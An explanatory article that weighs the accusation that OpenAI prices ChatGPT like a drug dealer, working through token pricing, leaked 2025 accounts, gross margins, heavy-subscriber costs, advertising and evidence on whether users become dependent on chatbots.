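# The accusation that OpenAI uses "crack cocaine" pricing

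## What the critics said about OpenAI's pricing

"Crack cocaine" pricing is a hostile name for how OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, charges for its products. Critics say that OpenAI gives its products away, or sells them for less than they cost to run, until people depend on them, and that it will then raise the price. The name comes from Victor Tangermann's *OpenAI Is Taking the “Crack Cocaine” Approach to Pricing*, which the technology news site Futurism published on 16 June 2026.

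ChatGPT was free when OpenAI released it in November 2022. OpenAI added a $20-a-month plan called Plus in February 2023 and a $200 plan called Pro in late 2024, while keeping a free version (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026, about 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a podcast interview with Nick Turley, who runs the product. Michigan Public (2026) reported that only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026. A woman who spends $40 a month on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini told the reporter that the free versions are good enough for most people.

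### The Futurism article

Tangermann starts with OpenAI's finances. The company's net loss grew from $5 billion in 2024 to $39 billion in 2025, though he passes on the caveat that much of this was an accounting charge. He writes that, under this financial pressure, OpenAI and many of its competitors are debating whether to replace open-ended monthly subscriptions with charges for the computing power customers use. He quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on selling intelligence by the meter, and concludes that this sounds a lot like a drug dealer who floods the market with an addictive product and raises the price once users are dependent. Futurism illustrated the article with a mocked-up picture of Altman holding out a crack pipe.

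The metaphor came from a Reddit user, who summarised OpenAI's method as "Give it to people for free, get them hooked, then jack up prices." Tangermann quotes one other critic, also an anonymous Reddit user, who thinks that all the AI companies are heavily subsidising their flat-rate plans and can't keep doing so. This complaint is milder because it doesn't imply that the companies meant the subsidy as bait.

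Two Reddit comments are weak support for the headline, and the rest of the evidence is uneven. Tangermann gives no evidence that users are dependent. His most startling example, a firm that ran up half a billion dollars in charges in one month, concerns Claude, a product of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He also writes that a $200 subscription can cost OpenAI as much as $14,000, but that figure is what a customer would pay for the same usage at OpenAI's list prices, as Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* makes clearer. He acknowledges in his last paragraph that a price war could force AI companies to lower their prices, which would prevent the later price increase that the comparison to a drug dealer assumes.

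The metaphor also doesn't quite match the news. The Reddit user was talking about people who get the product free, but the change Tangermann describes, from a monthly fee to charging by usage, would affect people who already pay.

### Tokens, subscriptions and meters

How such a change would affect a customer depends on how much that customer uses. Usage is measured in tokens, which are chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. SmarterX explains, in an account of the same list-price figures, that AI companies count both the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes back.

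OpenAI gives free users a limited amount of use. Subscribers to a plan such as Plus pay a flat monthly rate for an allowance, the amount they can use before OpenAI stops them or charges extra. Developers and firms can also connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface). For that they pay the API price, a published rate per million tokens. This is metered billing, the way most households buy electricity. OpenAI already billed API customers this way in June 2026, and the open question was whether it would bill ChatGPT subscribers this way too.

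Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists the rates. GPT-5.5, whose successor OpenAI announced ten days after the Futurism article, cost $5 per million tokens sent and $30 per million tokens written. Take a light user who asks ten questions a day. Suppose each question comes to 1,000 tokens, counting the earlier conversation that the model has to reread, and each answer to 500. Over thirty days that makes 300,000 tokens in and 150,000 out:

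$$0.3 \times \$5 + 0.15 \times \$30 = \$6$$

On a meter this person would pay $6 instead of the $20 that Plus costs. Now take a programmer who has the model work through a large body of code all day, and who gets through 200 million tokens in and 10 million out in a month:

$$200 \times \$5 + 10 \times \$30 = \$1{,}300$$

The Pro plan costs $200. OpenAI charges a discounted $0.50 per million tokens for text that the model has recently processed. If nine-tenths of the programmer's input qualifies, the bill drops to $490, still well over twice the subscription. The amounts of use in this example are invented, but the prices are OpenAI's. Altman said on a livestream that the heaviest user inside OpenAI consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $500,000.

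Charging by usage would therefore cut the price for some subscribers and raise it steeply for others. The price would also depend on the model. The light user's month would cost 24 cents on Luna, a small model whose price OpenAI cut by 80% in July 2026. The drug comparison still has some force, because the subscribers facing the rise are those who use the product most and would plausibly find it hardest to give up.

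A company can also choose something between a flat fee and a pure usage charge. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* describes three such arrangements, each of which can be best for the seller, depending on circumstances. Customers can buy credits and spend them down, commit to a minimum monthly spend in return for a lower rate per token, or pay a flat fee plus a charge for each token.

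### Altman's remark about a meter

Tangermann's main evidence that subscriptions might be ending is a sentence he says Altman spoke "earlier this month", meaning June. Altman said it three months earlier, on 11 March, when BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026) records him appearing at the investment company's conference in Washington. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the remark the next morning. The error matters a little because, placed in June, the remark looks like a response to the losses that had just become public. In March, Altman was explaining to investors, politicians and labour leaders why OpenAI wanted so many data centres.

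Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, contains the full exchange. The interviewer asked about Altman's view that computing power brings in revenue. Altman answered that every model company's business would look like selling tokens, at prices that depended on the model's size and how much reasoning it did. He compared AI to the water and power supply, and predicted that customers would "buy it from us on a meter". He said that if OpenAI had too little computing power, it would have to turn buyers away, or the price would rise until mostly rich people could pay, or society would have to ration AI by central planning. To avoid this, he proposed to "just flood the market".

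That last phrase is close to the one Tangermann uses for his drug dealer, but Altman was describing a way to keep the price from rising. A few minutes earlier he had said that he wanted intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", an old energy industry slogan that he admitted hadn't quite worked out. The two remarks don't fit together well, since something too cheap to meter wouldn't be sold by the meter. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* was less generous and imagined people unable to pay their intelligence bill.

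Altman did not announce the end of subscriptions, or even mention them in that answer, but some later coverage said he had. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*, which returned to the debate in June, dated the speech correctly but reported that Altman predicted users would buy intelligence by the unit "rather than through subscriptions".

Tangermann would have done better to quote Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who talked about subscriptions directly in the BG2Pod interview published four days after the summit. Turley said that an unlimited plan might now make as little sense as an unlimited electricity plan, because some people need a great deal of it, and that he would be very surprised if OpenAI's plans did not change. DigitalToday connected his comments with Altman's that same month. heise online's *Usage-based payment* summarises an earlier interview in which Altman said that OpenAI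 was considering charges based on use, and that a customer might want to spend $1,000 in one month and much less in others.

So the prediction in the Futurism piece had some basis, even if the quotation did not show it. OpenAI's next step was less drastic, since subscribers still paid a monthly fee. In September 2026 it launched new pricing tiers, which are covered in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026). From 31 October it let subscribers draw on one allowance for both ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex and began counting that allowance in tokens, while Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month stayed on sale, according to *赛博义父终于扛不住了* (梁, 2026).

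### What OpenAI has said

Tangermann prints no comment from OpenAI and does not say whether he asked for one. The closest thing to a defence is Turley's account of how the prices came about. He told BG2Pod that ChatGPT was free because OpenAI meant it as a demonstration and planned to shut it down after a month. It became so popular that the company's computers could not keep up, and OpenAI used a paid plan to decide whom to turn away. He called the route to subscriptions "sort of accidental". Fortune reported that Altman said he personally chose Pro's $200 price and expected to make money on it. If both men are right, nobody set the early prices to lure customers in.

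They have an obvious interest in describing the beginning as accidental, and even if it was, a plan could have come later. Turley also said that when OpenAI had to pick a measure of success, he would rely entirely on long-term retention, meaning whether people are still coming back months later. He takes that as a sign that the product solves their problems. A critic will take it as a sign that they are hooked, and retention alone doesn't show which of them is right.

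Altman has conceded more about the size of customers' bills. In the livestream that Axios covered two weeks before the Futurism article, he said that concern about cost had become a "huge issue".

### An older complaint

Many people had already said what the Reddit user said. The blogger David Rosenthal has the best claim to the drug comparison. A week after Futurism's headline, Rosenthal (2026) recalled in *AI's Affordability Crisis* having written a year earlier that the AI companies were running "the drug-dealer's algorithm", in which the first one is free. He said they hoped users would be addicted enough to pay vastly more by the time investors wanted a return. A forum user called gid had been passing the comparison on. Rosenthal credits the earliest doubts to David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who asked in September 2023 where the revenue to justify all the spending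 on AI would come from.

Other writers made related charges but assigned blame differently. Particle, an Australian science magazine, called free AI a trap and emphasized work habits, arguing that once a tool is part of how a business runs, replacing it costs too much. RealClearBooks' *The Era of Cheap AI Is Over* (2026), published a week before Futurism's piece, said AI companies were burning investors' money to "manufacture dependency" and then profit from captive users. In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) also described companies as "hooking" users, but compared them with Amazon and Uber, which sold cheaply for years before they had to cover their costs. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told Axios that the big labs would raise prices after going public "because they have to", without accusing them of a trick.

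In *Many ChatGPT users genuinely feel they are getting more value*, published the same day as the Futurism article, Schwartz (2026) took up the opposite complaint, that ChatGPT was too cheap, since subscribers felt they were getting more for the same fee than a year before. Four days earlier, PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was considering significant price cuts, in the same week that Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month.

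### The charge in five premises

These critics agree that AI is cheap now and will cost more later. They differ on whether users are addicted, or merely stuck, or just about to lose a bargain, and on whether anyone planned it. The full accusation, as the Reddit user and Tangermann put it, needs all of the following to be true of OpenAI:

1. **Below-cost selling.** OpenAI charges its customers less than it spends on serving them.
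2. **Dependence.** Users find it hard to do without the product, whether from compulsion, attachment or the loss of a skill they used to have.
3. **Difficulty of leaving.** Customers face a high switching cost: moving to a rival would lose them so much money, time or quality that they would sooner pay more and stay.
4. **Later price rises.** Once people rely on the product, OpenAI raises the effective price, which is what a customer pays for a given amount of use or finished work, whatever the listed fee.
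5. **Deliberate wrongdoing.** OpenAI set out to bring this about, and doing so wrongs its users.

Each of these can be true without the others. A supermarket can sell milk at a loss without getting its customers addicted. Someone who depends on coffee can still easily change brands, while a firm may be stuck with accounting software that its staff dislike. Prices can go up because electricity or chips cost more, even if there was no earlier discount to recover. And a company can plan to trap its customers but fail because a competitor undercuts it.

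Cheap-first pricing is also an ordinary commercial strategy, in which a business sells at a low price or a loss to win customers and expects higher prices or margins later. Amazon and Uber, which Axios cited as comparisons, both did this. To justify the comparison to a drug dealer, a critic also has to show that OpenAI's users are dependent, that they cannot easily go elsewhere, and that the company meant to exploit them.

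## Does OpenAI charge less than its service costs?

Someone who says that OpenAI sells at a loss may mean that a particular subscriber costs the company more than he pays, that its paying customers as a group don't cover the cost of serving them, or that it spends more than it earns once research is included. OpenAI certainly spends more than it earns. But its paying customers as a group seem to cover the cost of their own service, and most of the evidence suggests that they cover the cost of serving free users too. OpenAI loses money on the free users and some of the heaviest subscribers.

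The $39 billion net loss that Tangermann cites doesn't show whether OpenAI charges less than its service costs. A pharmaceutical company can sell a pill for ten times what it costs to make and still report a loss, because it spends even more on looking for new drugs. The comparison in the Futurism headline holds only if OpenAI loses money on the service itself, as a street dealer does on every free sample.

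### The 2025 accounts

OpenAI is a private company, and the best figures for its finances come from a leak. On 15 June 2026, Ed Zitron, a journalist and persistent critic of the AI companies, published the main lines of its audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times had verified the accounts. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was wary of leaked numbers and preferred to wait for the versions OpenAI would have to publish if it went public.

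| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Cost of revenue is what a company spends directly on providing its service. For OpenAI this is mostly the cost of inference, which is running a trained model to answer users. The cost of training a model comes under research and development. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of its 2025 research budget to Microsoft, which rents it computers, and Zitron thinks this was most likely for training. In both years OpenAI spent more on research than it earned from all its customers.

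Tangermann's $39 billion is the net loss, $38.53 billion before rounding. It is larger than the operating loss because it includes a $41.55 billion charge that involved no cash. Some of OpenAI's investors held warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at an agreed price, or interests that would convert into shares. Accountants treat both as something the company owes, so when OpenAI became more valuable, the amount it owed grew and it had to record the increase as a loss. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relays an insider's explanation that the charge came from OpenAI's former corporate structure, which it gave up in 2025 when it became a for-profit company.

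The rest is arithmetic. Interest income and other small items took off about $2.1 billion, and OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of the loss to other owners of parts of the group:

$$20.92 + 41.55 - 2.12 - 21.82 = 38.53$$

So investors' growing confidence in OpenAI made its losses look worse, and the net loss doesn't show whether ChatGPT is too cheap. Without the $41.55 billion charge, the $60.35 billion loss would have been $18.8 billion, not closer to $8 billion, as TechSpot wrote. Eight billion is about how much cash OpenAI used during the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

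### Paying customers and free users

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. For 2025 the accounts give

$$\frac{13.07 - 7.50}{13.07} = 42.6\%$$

OpenAI spent 57 cents to provide each dollar's worth of service. Its margin had been 28% in 2024. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* makes the same calculation and argues that Zitron's own documents refute his belief that OpenAI loses money on its customers.

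The margin is only this healthy if cost of revenue includes the cost of serving free users. TechSpot reported in June 2026 that about 50 million of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users subscribed to a paid plan. The most careful estimate of what the rest cost is in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. The paper starts from press reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion went on paying users. That leaves about $4 billion for free users. PitchBook, which tracks private companies, estimates $2.9 billion.

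Four billion dollars comes to less than $5 for each of the roughly 850 million free users at the end of the year. The true average must be higher, because ChatGPT had only about 300 million weekly users when the year began, but even $7 a year would be a small amount to spend on giving someone a free sample.

Outsiders disagree about where this money appears in the accounts. PitchBook includes it in gross margin, and a reader's comment on Obsolete quotes an unnamed article that does the same. Sevilla and colleagues think it is counted in sales and marketing, because free use is how OpenAI mainly advertises itself. Zitron suspects this too, but considers it a way to make the margin look better. He thinks $5.73 billion would be absurd as a real marketing budget, since it is more than Coca-Cola spends, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”，比可口可乐还多，可能把毛利率“做高”了*.

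The figures mostly suggest that OpenAI counts the cost of serving free users as sales and marketing. Sacra, another firm that analyses private companies, puts the inference cost for 2025 at $8.4 billion. That is more than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue, so at least some of it must be on another line. Microsoft also takes about 20% of OpenAI's revenue under their partnership, although neither company had publicly confirmed the rate when Sevilla and colleagues wrote. That share would be $2.6 billion for 2025, and normal accounting rules would put it in cost of revenue. The remaining cost of revenue would be $4.9 billion, which is close to the reported cost of serving paying users alone.

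According to Zitron's list of payments, OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and only $527 million under sales and marketing. If OpenAI booked $4 billion of free use as marketing, most of that use must have run on other companies' computers, which is possible but a little odd.

The accounts are also hard to reconcile with an earlier leak. Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025) discusses documents Zitron had seen, according to which OpenAI spent $5.02 billion on inference with Microsoft in the first half of 2025. At that rate the year's bill would have been over $10 billion, but the two Microsoft payments just mentioned total $6.6 billion. The documents may have measured something else, or OpenAI may book some inference as research. That would be reasonable when one model writes text to train another, but misleading if the text was for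 customers.

In the most extreme version of Zitron's suspicion, all of OpenAI's marketing expense paid for free use. Serving everyone would then have cost $7.50 billion plus $5.73 billion, or $13.23 billion, against revenue of $13.07 billion, for a gross margin of about minus 1%. The true margin must be higher, because OpenAI does employ salespeople and has bought a Super Bowl advertisement. If $4 billion of the marketing expense paid for free use, the margin would be 12%. So even in the extreme case, OpenAI's customers roughly covered the cost of serving themselves and several hundred million free users.

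### Why the reported margins differ

Other press reports of OpenAI's margin seem to contradict each other. The Information, a technology news site, reported a "compute margin" of about 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024 and 35% in January 2024. This is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. OpenAI did not release the number and declined to comment on it, according to *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025). Two months later, The Information reported that OpenAI's "adjusted gross margin" for all of 2025 was 33%. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the margin had been 40% in 2024, and OpenAI had aimed for 46%. Inference costs had quadrupled, and OpenAI had to buy extra computing power at short notice and at higher prices.

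The figures fit together fairly well if they differ in whether they include free users and Microsoft's 20%. This table takes $4.5 billion for paying users, $4 billion for free users and $2.6 billion for Microsoft:

| Costs counted | Resulting margin | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users only | 66% | 70% compute margin, October 2025 |
| Paying users and Microsoft's share | 46% | 43%, from the audited accounts |
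| Paying and free users | 35% | 33% adjusted gross margin |
| Paying users, free users and Microsoft's share | 15% | none |

This reconciliation is inferred from press reports, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. If it is roughly right, the conflicting claims about the margin don't mean that anyone lied. Paying customers would be paying almost three times what it costs to run the models for them, and OpenAI would be spending more than a third of the resulting profit on people who use the models for free.

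OpenAI doesn't appear to have sold below cost to paying customers in general in 2025. The free version, which is what the Reddit user had in mind, is plainly priced below cost. But this doesn't show that OpenAI needs to recover the money from free users later, because its subscribers and business customers were already covering it.

### Adding the cost of research

Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have both suggested that each AI model earns back what it cost to develop, and that a company reports a loss only because it is already paying for the next, larger model. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They estimated OpenAI's total revenue in those four months at $6 billion and its inference costs, for free and paying users together, at $4 billion. That gives a gross margin of about 30%, with a 90% confidence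 interval of 25% to 45%.

They then added $1 billion for the staff who keep the service running, $0.5 billion for marketing and $0.2 billion for offices and administration. This left OpenAI at about break-even, with a central estimate of a minus 5% margin, and Microsoft's share pushed it into a loss. GPT-5 earned about $2 billion in gross profit during its four months as the top model, far less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research in the four months before its release.

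Sevilla and colleagues derived their inference cost from the 33% reported in the press, by assuming that costs rose in step with revenue through the year, so the 30% isn't independent support for that figure. Their finding on research has stronger support. They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, but the accounts that Zitron published five months later show $19.18 billion, so the shortfall was probably larger than they thought.

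A critic could argue that customers should cover research because it is a running cost, like restocking a shop. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and an AI company that stopped developing new models would soon have little that anyone wanted to buy. This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's finances can go on as they are, but a weaker reason to call the price a lure, because the research bill stays the same when one more person subscribes. A customer who pays $20 for a service that costs $7 to provide leaves OpenAI $13 better off, however much it is spending on GPT-6. Courts have their own measures of cost, but by this one investors are paying for research and the users being subsidised are those on the free plan.

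The cost of research puts OpenAI under pressure to find more money. It could raise prices, but it could also sign up more customers, cut the cost of each answer, sell advertisements or ask its investors for more.

### The SemiAnalysis test

Some customers may cost far more than they pay, even if the average customer does not. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis measured how much a single subscriber could use. It bought one of each plan from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long programming tasks until it reached the weekly limit, and calculated what the tokens would have cost at API prices. According to Tom's Hardware, it found that a $200 plan provided about $14,000 of usage a month from OpenAI and about $8,000 from Anthropic. Many people had believed that such a plan was worth about $2,000 a month at most.

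The $14,000 is a list-price value and not OpenAI's cost, as Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* also points out. To estimate the cost, SemiAnalysis assumed that OpenAI charges API customers four times what it spends on generating the tokens, which is a gross margin of 75%. On that assumption, a subscriber who drained the $200 plan would cost OpenAI

$$\$14{,}000 \times 0.25 = \$3{,}500$$

This is still a heavy loss on one customer. The next step is to find out how much of the allowance he can use before OpenAI starts to lose money on him, which is the break-even utilisation. If the monthly fee is *P*, the full allowance is worth *V* at API prices, and *m* is the margin on API sales, then using a fraction *u* of the allowance costs OpenAI *uV*(1 − *m*). Setting this equal to the fee gives

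$$u = \frac{P}{V(1-m)} = \frac{\$200}{\$14{,}000 \times 0.25} = 5.7\%$$

Tom's Hardware gives the break-even points for the smaller plans but not the value of their allowances. Running the formula backwards supplies the missing values:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Full allowance at API prices | Cost of serving it, at a 75% margin | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | about $700 | $175 | 11.4% |
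| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | about $3,500 | $875 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| Claude Pro | $20 | about $400 | $100 | 20% |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | about $2,000 | $500 | 20% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | $2,000 | 10% |

The assumed 75% API margin is the weakest part of the calculation. David Rosenthal calls it implausible on DSHR's Blog (2026), and OpenAI's other margins give some reason to agree with him, since the highest of them, the compute margin, was 70%. If the API margin were 50%, the break-even point for the $200 plan would fall to 2.9%, and a subscriber who used the plan's full allowance would cost OpenAI $7,000. That cost would reach $14,000 only if OpenAI made nothing on its API.

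The one argument for the larger number is that when OpenAI is short of computers, each token a subscriber uses is one it could have sold to someone else at the full API price. OpenAI has had such shortages, but the argument also assumes that other buyers would take all of those tokens at list price. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that OpenAI couldn't find enough buyers at that price.

The percentages also sound worse than they are. Multiply the break-even utilisation by the value of the allowance, and the allowance cancels out:

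$$uV = \frac{P}{1-m}$$

At a 75% margin, OpenAI loses money on a subscriber whose monthly usage would cost more than four times the subscription fee at API prices, which is $80 on Plus and $800 on the $200 plan. That threshold doesn't depend on the size of the allowance OpenAI advertises. A break-even point of 5.7% of the allowance therefore means that the allowance is very large. If OpenAI halved the allowance, the break-even point would double to 11.4%, even though an ordinary subscriber's usage and cost to OpenAI would stay the same.

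### Typical use

The light user in the earlier example, who asks ten questions a day, would pay $6 a month at API prices. If OpenAI's margin on those prices is 75%, serving him costs $1.50, and he pays $20. The programmer on the $200 plan is also profitable. His use came to $490 at API prices after the discount for recently processed text, so serving him costs about $120. Without the discount, his use would come to $1,300, and OpenAI would lose $125 on him.

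Most people do not use the service as SemiAnalysis did. Suppose that a hundred people subscribe to Plus, of whom ninety-five are light users and five drain their allowance every month. Serving the light users costs OpenAI $142.50 in total, and serving the other five costs $875. OpenAI takes in $2,000 and keeps almost half. Up to ten of the hundred could drain their allowance without OpenAI losing money on the group, or about five if the API margin were only 50%. These proportions are invented, but gyms and buffets also rely on light users to cover the cost of heavy ones.

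A subscriber can be very unprofitable without trying to be. Simon Willison, a programmer who describes himself as a moderately heavy user and doesn't keep the software running day and night, added up thirty days of his own use in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. He paid $200 in subscriptions and used $980 worth of Codex and $1,200 worth of Anthropic's equivalent at API prices. If half of the $200 went to OpenAI, it lost about $145 on him at a 75% margin, and it would have needed a margin of about 90% to break even. His Codex use was roughly 28% of what SemiAnalysis found available in a $100 plan.

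Expensive plans also attract the heaviest users. In January 2025, a month after OpenAI launched its $200 plan, Altman said the company was losing money on it because people used it "much more than we expected", Fortune reported. A plan can lose money this way while the business as a whole earns a margin.

Tom's Guide says that the typical subscriber stays well under the break-even point, but gives no figures for typical use. OpenAI's 70% compute margin in October 2025 is better evidence, though indirect, because OpenAI could hardly have reached it if most paying users cost more than their fees. That figure also includes API customers, who pay for every token and could have made up for some losses on subscriptions. It also predates much of the growth in software agents, which work through long tasks by themselves and use far more tokens than a conversation does. But gross margin rose from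 33% to 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, so losses on heavy users hadn't outweighed earnings from the others by then.

OpenAI therefore subsidizes only its free users and a group of intensive users, many of them programmers. The ordinary Plus subscriber, who asks a few questions a day, probably pays more than their use costs OpenAI.

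### The accounts in 2026

OpenAI has grown quickly since then, but its losses still exceed its revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, while the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The adjusted loss leaves out the shares OpenAI gives its staff, which were worth another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026).

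OpenAI lost $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter. Excluding about $2.3 billion in shares, it lost roughly $1.23 for every dollar of revenue. That figure rose to $1.50 in the second quarter and fell to $1.09 in the third.

These losses include research as well as the cost of serving customers, so a larger loss doesn't show that OpenAI charged less relative to what the service costs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits the recovery to new models, software agents and "aggressive price cuts". 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that paying users have passed 100 million, and businesses now bring in about half of revenue. The accusation compares OpenAI to a dealer who raises prices once his customers are hooked, but in the autumn OpenAI was earning more by selling more at lower prices.

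Anthropic is a useful comparison because it sells similar products to many of the same people. In the same quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of only $567 million after research costs. The two companies count sales through partners differently, so the revenue figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Anthropic's result suggests that a company can nearly fund frontier research from what customers pay now. OpenAI's losses are due in good part to its own decisions about how much to spend and how many people to serve for free.

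OpenAI expects its margins to improve. Early in 2026, it forecast gross margins of 52% to 67% in the coming years and no positive cash flow until 2030, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July OpenAI was telling investors it would use up $278 billion before its finances turned around. Low margins now and higher ones later are what we would expect from cheap-first pricing, but the forecast for 2026 doesn't depend on raising prices. OpenAI expected revenue of $30 billion for the year, and Sacra puts its projected inference cost at $14.1 billion. OpenAI would reach the resulting 53% margin if sales grew faster than the cost of running the models.

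### Advertising

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from free users. The company began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had once called them a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By the end of August, annualized advertising revenue was $1 billion. That is about 2% of OpenAI's total annualized revenue a month later, which was $50 billion, and about a quarter of what free users cost the company in 2025.

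According to *OpenAI Plans on Marketing Its Way To Glory. Bonne Chance!* (Battelle, 2026), OpenAI plans to raise its advertising revenue from nothing in 2025 to over $100 billion in 2030, a level Google took nearly two decades to reach. Sevilla and colleagues used a lower projection of $2 per free user in 2026 and up to $15 in 2030. At $15 each, advertising would comfortably pay for the free version at 2025 costs, and OpenAI would not need to make those users subscribe. But the $100 billion plan would require about $36 a year from each user, even if OpenAI reaches its target of 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, compared with a little over $1 in August 2026.

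## Are users dependent on ChatGPT?

OpenAI loses money on its free version, which only works as bait if people who try it find it hard to stop using it. The Reddit user called these people "hooked", which could mean several things.

Someone with an addiction has lost control over how much they use something, keeps using it although it harms them, and often suffers when they stop. Someone with a habit might open ChatGPT every morning without thinking about it, but could stop without much difficulty. Emotional attachment is a bond with the chatbot like that with a friend or partner. Reliance means needing the chatbot to get something done because a skill has faded or was never learned.

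A habit gives a seller little power to raise prices, because an increase tends to make people reconsider what they pay for. Attachment, reliance and addiction would all make it easier for OpenAI to charge more, but only addiction fits the comparison with crack.

### The clinical criteria

Psychiatrists diagnose a substance use disorder using eleven criteria in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Meeting two or three indicates a mild disorder, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one, according to *DSM-5 Criteria for Alcohol and Cannabis Use Disorders*. People often reserve the word "addiction" for severe cases, as *Workplace Supported Recovery from Substance Use Disorders* explains. The left column below groups the criteria as that paper does, and the right column gives the nearest equivalent for a chatbot.

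| Criteria for a substance use disorder | Nearest equivalent in chatbot use |
|---|---|
| Craving, tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and withdrawal | An urge to chat, ever longer sessions, and distress when the chatbot is unavailable. No chemical enters the body, so the likeness is only psychological |
| Using more than intended, and failing to cut down | The same, with hours in place of doses |
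| Spending a great deal of time on the substance, and giving up other activities for it | The same, but only if the time isn't simply work |
| Neglecting duties, continuing despite social problems, continuing despite health problems, and using in dangerous situations | Mostly the same, though physical danger seldom applies |

A checklist can mislead because the criterion about time also fits useful tools. An accountant can spend a great deal of time on spreadsheets without being addicted to them. Loss of control and continued use despite harm are better signs of dependence, because usefulness doesn't explain them.

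Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) point out in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* that there is no official diagnosis for addiction to social chatbots. Psychologists also define attachment strictly. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, explores the world more confidently because of them, and suffers when they are apart. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues that applied definitions of this kind to twelve studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that the studies didn't show either true attachment or a distinct addiction. The set of studies was small and incomplete, so better ones might still find either condition.

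Some people describe their own chatbot use in terms of addiction. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) collects posts about relapse, withdrawal and deliberate attempts to quit, including some by people whose distress continued after they stopped. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes people absorbed in role-play, people who treat the chatbot as a companion, and people who can't stop pursuing questions with it. Based on these accounts, a few users probably meet several of the criteria, but we can't estimate how many, because people who feel fine about their chatbot use have little reason to post about it.

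### The OpenAI and MIT studies

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full an experiment that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. The researchers recruited 2,539 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They offered $100 for finishing, and 981 people did. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

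One questionnaire measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Problematic use, which means compulsive use with bad consequences, averaged 1.20, also close to the minimum.

The participants could use their accounts as much as they liked beyond the daily task. On average they spent 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the task required, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. We would expect much heavier use if ChatGPT were as addictive as cocaine. But the trial lasted only four weeks, and nearly half of the participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, perhaps on their own accounts.

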